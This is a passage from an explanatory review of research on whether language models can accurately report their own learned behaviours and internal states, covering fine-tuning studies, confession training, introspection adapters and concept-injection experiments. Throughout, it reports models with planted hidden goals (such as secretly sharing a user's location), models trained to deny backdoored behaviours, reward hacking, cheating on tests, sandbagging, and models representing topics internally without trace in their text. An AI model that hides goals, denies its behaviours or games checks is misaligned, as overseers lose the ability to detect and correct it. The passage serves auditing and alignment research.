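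A vector that is the same for every prompt can't carry information about what the model is doing on a particular prompt. If the vector pushes the model toward the idea of risk, the model will pick gambles and also answer "risk" when asked for its preference, much as Lindsey's imagined network outputs "love". The report is accurate because it has the same cause as the behaviour, but the model need not have represented anything about itself. There was also no sign of a general ability to self-describe, since the vectors for risk and for code pointed in nearly unrelated directions and using either one in the other setting had little effect.

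A model's self-descriptions can also change when further training changes its behaviour again. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations (emergent misalignment). They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the replies were and asked the models to rate themselves, on scales from 0 to 1.

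| Average over three model sizes | Original | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Self-rating, trivia | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Harmfulness, code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Self-rating, code | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, the self-ratings and harmfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.79. Their levels are not directly comparable, because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten replies to provocative prompts. But in the trivia models, the self-ratings fell most of the way back while the behaviour did not. A developer who relied on the ratings would have overestimated how well the correction worked.

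### Reporting the weights behind a choice

A question with two possible answers leaves a lot of room for luck. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers instead. They invented 100 tasks in which a model chooses on behalf of a character, for example a vacuum system for Jason Bourne. The options in each task differed on five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character prefers the option with the higher score:

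score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here each a is the option's value on one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight of that attribute. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned from 50 choices per character without being given the weights. The researchers then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

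Suppose the results for Bourne are as follows:

| Attribute | Option A | Option B | Weight behind the choices | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction | 0.2 | 0.8 | −60 | −50 |
| Noise | 0.7 | 0.5 | 80 | 70 |
| Dirt capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | −70 |
| Hose reach | 0.9 | 0.4 | −30 | 40 |
| Filtration | 0.7 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 |

Under the weights behind the model's choices, option A scores −12 + 56 + 5 − 27 + 28 = 50 and option B scores 3, so the model picks A. The Bourne in this example prefers a loud machine with weak suction, which common sense would not suggest. The reported weights give scores of 47 and −5, so they predict the same choice, even though two of them have the wrong sign. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.54.

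That was also GPT-4o's correlation across all the tasks, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.50. Without the fine-tuning, the models' reports had almost no correlation with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01). The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled, raising the correlation between the reported weights and those the model used from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. All the new tasks were choices between options with five attributes, so the results are evidence of transfer to new content but not to a new kind of process.

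In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that a model can learn new preferences without learning to report them accurately. They trained open Qwen3 models of several sizes on choices alone. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. In a further run of that model, after 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. In two smaller models, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices, which the researchers cannot explain.

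The position of the preferences in the network seems to affect how well a model can report them. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the preferences moved about five or six layers earlier as the reports improved. A 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. This fits the limit that layer order places on self-reports.

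### Explaining a computation

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about individual steps inside a network, using existing interpretability methods to supply the correct answers. The models had to say what kind of text activates a given feature, how the output would change if the researchers replaced some of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", and whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer.

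| Question | Model trained to explain itself | Another model trained to explain it | Without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activates this feature? (Llama 3.1 8B, score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| What would swapping activations do? (Qwen3 8B, exactly right) | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| What would removing the hint do? (Qwen3 8B, exactly right) | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training examples for features, Llama explaining itself reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen explaining Llama reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's. This matters because correct explanations take a lot of work to produce.

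Much of a model's advantage in explaining its own features seems to come from a shared format. Li and colleagues gave the explainer the feature's vector directly, and a different model had to learn to translate it. Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9 when its translation step started from random numbers and 74.1 when they fitted that step beforehand. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, as good as the model explaining itself. The hint question gives better evidence of privileged access, since the explainer receives only text. But they compared Qwen with a model from another family, and, as with Binder's experiments, a nearly identical model might have done as well.

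They also kept the explained model fixed and trained a copy to do the explaining. Training a model to describe itself may change the model, and the description may no longer fit. Blandfort and Pawar observed this when they trained models to predict how often they would give way to a user. The predictions improved greatly, but the training also shifted the models' behaviour, so comparing the predictions with their behaviour before training overstated their self-knowledge.

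### Training models to disclose

A model may have the information and still not give it. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li, Phuong and Tan tried to change that by training GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples. In each example, the model answered a school-level question correctly or incorrectly and then, when asked, said truthfully whether the answer was right. The training covered both steps, so the model learned to make the mistakes as well as admit them.

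The researchers tested GPT-4.1 on long tasks with a hidden goal. In one, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside address, and to keep this confidential. Before the training, the model denied having a hidden goal every time. Afterwards it almost always admitted to one, and it rarely did so when it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals admitted with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

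The transfer from school questions to secret goals is striking, but the model could easily find its goal because it was written in the prompt. Li, Phuong and Tan point out that the results might differ for goals acquired in training. The training also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when a user's request conflicted with it, from 72% of the time to 61%. Since the order to keep the secret was in the system prompt, some disclosures may reflect disobedience more than honesty, although the researchers doubt that this was the main cause. The model could still carry out its hidden goals as well as before.

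OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed and report whether it followed them. A second model scores this confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. In one example, the model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

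The judge does not know whether the model broke a rule, so the method depends on honesty being easier to reward than lying. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why it might be. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward. If a confession that falsely denies cheating also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge, an honest one earns more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time, and a model that cheated can point to evidence that it did. In an experiment with a deliberately weak judge, the model learned to trick the judge in its answers, but its rate of confessing to failures still rose to nearly 100%.

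Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well, so if it had misbehaved in half of them, it would have left 8.8% of its misbehaviour unconfessed. Most of the failures to confess came from confusion, such as not realising it had made a mistake. In the follow-up, results seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because the model admitted to giving wrong answers without saying why. Confessions were also often less useful than the chain of thought for detecting a hint's influence. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

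They suggest that a confessing model may benefit from access to the activations behind its answer, but they have not yet tested whether its confessions are less accurate when another model wrote the transcript.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) confines the training for honest reporting to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on or off. The adapter is off while the model does its main work, so this training cannot change the behaviour the model later reports on.

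### Adapters that state what a model has learned

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) use an adapter that makes many models describe their own training. They fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context or adding errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter across these versions so that each described its own behaviour. A second stage of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

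The main test used the 56 models from *AuditBench* (2026), which gave each model a hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, and then trained it to deny that behaviour.

| Models tested | Result with the adapter | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models trained to deny a behaviour | An auditing agent found the behaviour 59% of the time, with ten guesses | 53% with the next-best tool |
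| 9 models that comply with harmful requests in code | One of five guesses was right 57.8% of the time | None reported |
| A model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system | It admitted 16 of 52 behaviours | 2 without the adapter |
| 2 models that deliberately underperform | 33.0% of replies claimed underperformance | 15.8% for models with other hidden behaviours |

The third model's reports never included the aim that connected its 52 behaviours, which was to get high scores from its reward system. The adapter also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the original Llama model, it reported many behaviours that the model did not have and that came from the adapter's own training set.

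Confessions can be false even without an adapter. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on four traits that nobody had trained into it, including inventing citations, and it admitted to them in 17.5% to 20% of answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted quirk confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals. These confessions largely followed from the wording of the question. An auditor therefore still needs to check a detailed confession against the model's behaviour.

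All these behaviours were planted on purpose, whereas developers often worry about accidental ones. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, most of them built for other purposes, and measured side effects on safety. A judge model scored each reply to a harmful request from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful):

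shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original

If the original model averages 1.4 on requests about hacking and the fine-tuned model averages 2.1, the correct report is that the model has become riskier in that category, with a shift of +0.7. Adapters trained on such reports also worked on new models and new categories of harm. A design that processes the fine-tuning's contribution separately generally did better than the standard adapter. But in both designs, the final report came mainly from late layers of the original model, so it is unclear how much the adapters draw on what changed.

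### Training that teaches denial

*AuditBench* studies models that were trained to deny hidden behaviours known to the researchers. This further training made the models admit the behaviours less often, but it did not erase the information, since 50 of the 56 models described theirs correctly at least once when fitted with an adapter. Training can also instil claims about inner states. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training on these reactions changed how often models said they needed something and how much they expected to be treated badly.

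DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, looked for trained denial in 115 models on the market. In 4,595 conversations, each model chose a creative writing prompt for its own enjoyment, wrote the piece, and then answered questions about what it had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the first replies and denied having experiences in 18.0% of the last. Rates varied widely by company. GPT-5.1 denied preferences in 5% of its first replies and experiences in 85% of its last, while Meta's Llama models rarely denied either. DeTure concludes that a model taught to misrepresent its own states "cannot be trusted to self-report accurately on anything else".

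That conclusion depends on three claims, and the study establishes none of them. First, the denials must be false, but DeTure acknowledges having no ground truth and measuring only whether a model's statements are coherent. A model that picks a prompt and then denies having experiences has not contradicted itself, because a system could have stable preferences without experiencing anything. Second, companies must have trained models to make the denials. The differences between companies make this plausible, but models could also have picked up the habit from older chatbot transcripts in their training data. Third, the dishonesty must spread to other self-reports, which DeTure did not measure and leaves to future work.

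The argument that dishonesty spreads relies on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on insecure code had broad effects. *Spilling the Beans* lends it some support, because if honesty about school questions can carry over to secret goals, dishonesty might carry over too. The available comparisons point the other way, though. Llama models almost never deny having experiences, but Llama 3.3 70B confessed to traits it had not been trained to have. OpenAI's GPT-5 models often deny having experiences, but one of them learned to confess its rule-breaking fairly accurately. These comparisons cover only two families of models, and the correlation DeTure proposes to measure, between denial and unfaithful reasoning across many models, would be a much better test.

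### Stored knowledge and live observation

A person can know that they are impatient because others have told them so, without noticing their impatience as it happens. Fine-tuned models may know about themselves in a similar way. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training that gave a model the weights guiding its choices may also have taught it to report them, without examining itself when asked. In that case, the model's stored description could later stop matching the weights it uses.

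Atkinson and colleagues tested whether a model's choices and its reports about them draw on the same stored preferences. They trained 32 pairs of adapters in which both chose equally well but only one reported accurately. For every adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. This suggests that choices and reports share more of the same stored preferences in the accurate reporters, which is some evidence of grounding. However, the two groups' scores overlapped too much to classify a single model reliably, and neither result shows that the network observes itself choosing.

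For many safety purposes, stored knowledge would be enough. A company that buys a fine-tuned model wants to know whether it has a backdoor, and a correct answer is equally useful whether the model inspected its internal processes or recalled a fact. Stored knowledge is less useful when it goes out of date, as it apparently did in Vaugrante's trivia models. Stored knowledge also can't explain a particular action. A coding agent may be able to report that it tends to cheat on tests, but not whether it deleted a particular file to hide a failure.

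### When nobody knows the right answer

Each of these methods trains on cases with known answers, in the hope that the model will also be accurate when nobody can check. As with the two reporters in eliciting latent knowledge, a model can earn the same training score in different ways. An adapter might learn to read off what fine-tuning changed, or it might learn which behaviours researchers like to plant and guess among them. Two results suggest that Shenoy's adapter does at least some guessing. It reported invented behaviours in the original Llama model, and adding 100 harmless role-playing models to its training set lowered its correct reports of hidden misbehaviour from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it learned to favour harmless answers.

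Errors in what researchers take to be true cause a different problem. Li, Phuong and Tan repeated their training with hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. When the model learned to call its answers false, which they were, most of its later honesty about hidden goals disappeared. When it learned to call them true, as it apparently believed, much of that honesty returned. Training therefore seems to encourage honesty when the labels match what the model believes. A researcher who is wrong about a model's inner workings could train it to say things it has reason to reject.

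The known cases are also unusually easy. Researchers plant one distinct behaviour at a time, shortly before asking about it, while a deployed model has many overlapping tendencies from all its training. Shenoy and colleagues ran a test somewhat closer to the deployed case, using two planted behaviours. When they added the behaviours after training the adapter, the models reported them in 22% and 26% of replies. When the behaviours were already in the model on which they built the adapter, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. The researchers could run even this test only because they knew what to look for.

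## Altering a model's internal state and asking whether it notices

When researchers fine-tune a model and then question it, the training may have taught it what to say. In concept injection, researchers instead alter a model's activations during a single conversation, without changing its weights, and ask whether it notices anything. They know which concept they added, so they can check the answer, and the text up to the question gives no clue to the concept.

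### How concept injection works

Researchers first need a vector that stands for a concept. Lindsey ran a model on two prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether the text was in capital letters, and subtracted one prompt's activations at one layer from the other's. In this example, the difference is a vector for "all capitals". For single words, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words.

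The result is a concept vector. Researchers also call it a steering vector, because adding it to the activations steers the model towards talking about the concept. They add it at one layer while the model processes a different conversation:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one token position, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0.5, 1.5, −0.5) and α = 2, then h′ = h + αv = (3, 2, −0.5). The later layers receive h′ and process it as usual. The model's replies don't change if α is too small and become incoherent if it is too large.

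In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the reply.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought and name the right concept, without mentioning the concept before the claim. This order matters because a vector for bread makes the model more likely to write "bread". If it wrote the word for no apparent reason before making the claim, it could infer from its own text that somebody had interfered.

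### What Claude detected

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials. The 20% figure is probably slightly too high, because Lindsey ran 50 trials at each combination of layer and strength and reported the best combination.

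Lindsey tested several simpler explanations for the model's reports. Injecting the same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, which is evidence against injection making the model say yes to everything. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed detections only because doing so let it mention the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.

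The network also doesn't seem to react only to unusually large activations, unlike the crude alarm in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. An alarm based on size alone should have responded equally to concept vectors and random vectors of the same size. But the model detected no random vectors until they were as large as concept vectors at four times the usual strength, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100.

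Detection depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies looked like introspection. Training also mattered, as models that had only been pretrained raised so many false alarms that none had a net score above zero. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but among the others, more capable models were not consistently better.

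Even a successful reply contains claims that the experiment can't confirm. When Lindsey injected the all-capitals vector, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting and said the thought was overly intense and stood out unnaturally. Lindsey verified only that the model detected an injection and roughly identified the concept. The rest may be embellishment, which the prompt would encourage by mentioning injected thoughts. Some replies also described emotional reactions to the injection, but the experiment did not test whether anything inside the model corresponded to them.

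### Thoughts, text and words the model did not choose

An injection might work by making the model misread its input, as if the word "bread" were in the prompt. To test this, Lindsey injected a word's vector as the model read an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." The model had to name the word that came to mind as it read the sentence in one version, and repeat the sentence in the other. Every Claude model in the comparison did both far more often than chance, so the injected concept had not simply overwritten the text. But naming the word is weak evidence of introspection, because the vector makes that word more likely anyway.

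Another experiment was closer to real use. Some interfaces let a user write the beginning of the model's reply, and people use this to get around safety training. Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, filled in "bread" as its answer, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector over the earlier sentence, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word. Injecting the vector only during the later question had no similar effect, so the answer depended on activations from before the word appeared. Lindsey had not asked Claude to look for injected thoughts, so this is the paper's best sign that a model uses information from its earlier activations without special prompting.

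It is less clear what information the model used. It may have compared "bread" with a stored plan for its answer. Or it may have worked out again what it would have said, and the altered activations made "bread" seem a natural response to the sentence. Lindsey treats these as two ends of a range. After accepting the word, Claude also invented a reason why bread had come to mind, much as Johansson and Hall's participants defended photographs they had not picked.

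Lindsey's fourth and last experiment tested whether models can control their internal states. The models had to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and Lindsey measured how closely the activations on the copied words matched the aquarium vector. The match was closer when the models were told to think about aquariums, and promising a reward for doing so worked about as well as an instruction. When told not to think about aquariums, the models still represented them slightly more than usual.

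Lindsey acknowledges that this ability may not require any awareness of internal states. It still matters for oversight, because Opus 4 and 4.1 could represent a topic internally while writing about something else, with practically no effect on the text. In both models, the match had faded to its normal level by the final layer.

### A general shift towards "yes"

Outside researchers can't alter the activations of Claude models, so they have repeated the main experiment on models with downloadable weights. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and compared the model's raw scores for "YES" and "NO", before their conversion to probabilities. Without an injection, "NO" was ahead by 3.96. A strong injection at the first layer narrowed the gap by 3.19, but this isn't good evidence of detection, because the same injection narrowed the gap by 3.22 on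 a factual question whose answer was obviously no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999.

*Introspection or entropy?* makes a similar comparison on other open models. It accepts that their reports can be accurate and grounded but argues that the reports do not meet Lindsey's other two criteria.

These results show that a "yes" from a small model means very little unless the experiment also checks for this shift. They do not account for Claude's performance, because Lindsey looked for the same shift and did not find it.

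Hahami and colleagues also designed two tasks that a model couldn't solve just by tending to say yes. In one, they injected a vector over one of ten sentences and asked which sentence it was. Llama was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In the other, they injected vectors over two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. Llama's accuracy reached 83%, compared with 50% by chance.

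The model showed both abilities only when the injection was in the early layers, and both had disappeared by about the tenth of its 32 layers. Hahami and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that earlier injections leave more layers to process the disturbance. But an injection in the first few layers is also similar to changing the words themselves. A model that picks out the altered sentence may be reacting to what looks like strange input, which is a less interesting ability than monitoring its own later processing.

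### Detection that does not reach the answer

A model may also detect an injection and still answer that it has not. *Latent Introspection* tested this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64 layers during the first exchange and removed it before asking the question. With a plain question, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer can use its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

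The researchers used the logit lens to see what happened inside the network. This method takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally converts the final vector into token probabilities, which shows roughly what the network would answer if it stopped at that layer. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, so an evaluator who looked only at the model's answers would have missed the earlier rise.

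The effect of the prompt is harder to interpret. A true explanation of the method could help a model find the right information, but a false one, claiming that the researchers had changed the model's weights, worked about as well. The highest accuracy, 84% against 50% for guessing, came from meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, worse than guessing.

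Injection barely affected answers to easy factual control questions. But on control questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it increased the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, it affected these answers more than answers to the introspection questions. Some of the apparent detection may therefore be a shift towards "yes" that appears only when the model is unsure.

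### Noticing that something happened, but not what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's main experiment on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, and Llama did so in 31.7%. Neither model raised a false alarm in 30 and 50 control trials, respectively. But neither named the right concept in more than 14% of coherent replies at any layer.

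Lederman and Mahowald found no relation between the models' wrong guesses and the injected concepts. If the models had some access to what the vector represented, even their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "lemon" when the concept was juice. Instead, the models favoured common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake.

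They then tried to separate detecting an injection from identifying it. In one test, they replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the injected word. This improved identification more than detection at every layer. In another, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Correct guesses also came later in its replies, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, while wrong guesses typically came after about 12.

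Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. When the models guess correctly, it is mostly because the injection keeps pushing the text towards the concept. Hahami and colleagues left naming the concept out of their experiments for the same reason, citing an argument by Morris and Plunkett.

*Latent Introspection* contains the main evidence on the other side. The researchers removed the vector before asking Qwen-32B to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the best prompt, the model was right 89% of the time for death and 86% for truth, but it never picked cats or bread correctly. Overall, its choice carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). A mechanism that detected only a generic disturbance could not have produced this result. But as Lederman and Mahowald point out, the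 activations left over from the injection may have made the right word more likely without the model recognising anything about its own state.

Their own controls were also stricter than most. While injecting a concept, they asked Qwen whether a researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. At one setting, it said yes in 29% of coherent replies, and it said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate, so a bias towards "yes" in this kind of conversation accounts for only part of the effect. At many other layers, however, Qwen was about as likely to report an injection in another model, about which it had no evidence, as in itself.

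An earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper focused on layers where reports about the model itself were more frequent than reports about another model, and took the difference as evidence of direct access. They later found that a longer prompt reduced reports about the model itself in much the same way, so prompt length could explain the difference. A shorter prompt about another model brought back part of the difference, but they are no longer confident in their first interpretation.

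*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, another attempt on that model, found no reply that met Lindsey's full standard at any of the layers and strengths it tried. Strong injections led Llama to name the concept, but the rest of the text was nonsense. The paper suggests that Claude may have done better because of how Anthropic trained it to play the assistant. The null result may be compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's, because they left incoherent replies out of their percentages. If only a fifth of the replies at some setting were coherent, and 12.9% of those named the right concept, the success rate over all trials would be 2.6%.

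Weak detection in these models doesn't mean that the architecture prevents it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect injections, and that it caught 95.5% of them with no false alarms. Hahami and colleagues warn that such accuracy may come from a learned shortcut. A shortcut could be good enough for a developer who only wants to detect tampering, as long as it also works on the kinds of tampering that occur in practice. But the result is weaker evidence about introspection, because the training may have created a detector for this one task.

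### When a prompt does the pushing

In all these experiments, injections also made the model's state unusual. A model could therefore succeed by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that the cause was internal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* separates the two possibilities with a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which the researchers inject nothing. Instead, they open the prompt with statements telling the model, for example, that it is obsessed with apples, that everything is about apples and that it must bring them up in every response. They then give the model the usual explanation of the experiment.

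The models first had to choose between Lindsey's two options, an injected thought or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also often reported injections in the gaslight trials. Gemma 3 27B did so in 48.5% of gaslight trials, although it detected only 10.9% of the real injections.

Those answers are not clearly wrong. A model that has to choose between "injected thought" and "nothing" has no good way to describe a prompt that demands constant talk of apples. The researchers therefore added a third option, manipulation through the prompt. With one of their two wordings, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

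| What the researchers did | Model says "nothing" | Model says "injection" | Model says "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Pushed the concept in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When the researchers injected a concept, Llama attributed the irregularity to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. With the other wording, it favoured the injection option and its accuracy was near chance. The paper concludes that the models may have a general sensitivity to irregularity, and that success with two options is not evidence of introspection. It does not conclude that the models lack introspection, and it suggests that training could probably teach them to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

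The table also contains some evidence for the other side. Llama reported an intervention of some kind in about 78% of trials with an injection, compared with 45% of gaslight trials and 34% of trials in which nothing happened. It therefore reacted more to the hidden change than to the visible one. The gaslight manipulation is visible in the prompt, so recognising it requires no introspection, yet Llama usually reported that nothing had happened. Some of its errors probably reflect a poor grasp of the task.

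The injections were also made very early in the model, at layer 2 of 80, because it detected them best there. A change at that depth may be particularly hard to distinguish from a change in the text. Lindsey's best results came from injections about two-thirds of the way through Claude, and nobody outside Anthropic can run the gaslight test on Claude.

A model can have access to its own state even if it mistakes the source of a change. The injected vector appears nowhere in the text, so a model that reliably reports something unusual must be using information from inside the network. Similarly, people who say they feel dizzy are reporting their own condition, even if they don't know whether the cause is an illness or the movement of a boat.

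*Can LLMs Introspect?* grants that injection experiments establish privileged access, but disputes whether the network represents its state as a state or only reacts to it. Even if a model correctly identified the source of the change, that would not settle the question. A model's report that something is unusual could still prompt a developer to investigate, but developers can't rely on these models to distinguish altered activations from a strange prompt.

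### A messy year of results

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026), the broadest attempt to sort out this evidence, repeated existing versions of the experiment on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results other explanations could account for. One complication is that many models deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AI systems. A model that says it has no thoughts will also say it detects no injected ones, whether or not the injection registered in its activations.

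Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that such complications account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. This conclusion depends partly on his assumption that we shouldn't expect current training to produce introspection. Someone who thought introspection likely could read the same results as signs of a real but unreliable ability. Shiller also says that we can't reach definitive conclusions, because only the leading companies can examine the models that are the most plausible candidates for introspection. He thinks those companies now have to show that their models differ from the open ones.

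That demand seems fair. Lindsey's figures for Claude are better controlled than most results on open models, but they come from one company's study of models that are now more than a year old. The most useful next step would be for Anthropic to run the newer controls on its current models, especially the gaslight trials and the questions about other models.

### From an artificial disturbance to ordinary reasoning

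Even a perfect score on these tests would leave most questions about self-reports unanswered. Models never encounter concept injection in training, as Lindsey points out, so a mechanism that detects it must have developed for some other purpose. Lindsey suggests it could be a check for activations that don't fit the context. Such a check would not help Claude explain how it added 36 and 59, because nothing unusual happened during that calculation. Nor would it have flagged Claude's false account of carrying the 1.

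A useful explanation also has to describe the content of a process, which the open models did worst at. A coding agent that deletes a test file to hide a failure may have normal activations while doing so. To report its reason, it would have to identify the goal behind the deletion, which is much harder than noticing that something is odd and guessing a concept such as "apple".

The experiment with filled-in words is closer to what an overseer needs, because the model's answer depended on its state before a particular output. If a model can check whether its words match what it was about to say, it might also be able to recognise an action that someone else's text forced on it. However, Lindsey found that this ability was most sensitive to injections at a different layer from the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey's simplest explanation for all the results is that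 the model uses several separate, narrow mechanisms, so success on one task is a poor guide to success on another.

Whether a model can detect injections also matters for testing it. *Latent Introspection* notes that researchers have proposed steering models that recognise when someone is testing them, altering their activations so that they behave as they would in normal use. A model that detects the steering may take it as a sign of a test.

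## Tracing how a self-report is produced inside the network

Control questions can make it less likely that a model reports an injection only because it has become more inclined to answer "yes" in general, but they can't show how the network reached its answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* explains that an intervention can make a self-report accurate even though the report doesn't depend on the state it describes, a problem Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. To rule that out, researchers have to trace the computation that produces the report.

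### Copying activations from one run to another

Their main tool is activation patching. A researcher runs a model twice on the same text, once with an injection and once without, and saves the output of each component. The components are usually the feed-forward parts and the attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. The researcher then repeats one run, replacing one component's output with the value saved from the other run. The later layers process the result as usual, and the researcher checks whether the report changes.

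Suppose a model reports an injection in 60% of altered runs and 0% of clean ones. If copying one component's clean output into the altered runs lowers the rate to 20%, most of the reports depended on that component. If copying its altered output into the clean runs raises the rate to 35%, that output is enough to cause some reports. A component can still matter if replacing its output doesn't lower the rate, because another component may compensate.

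### How an injection switches off a default "no"

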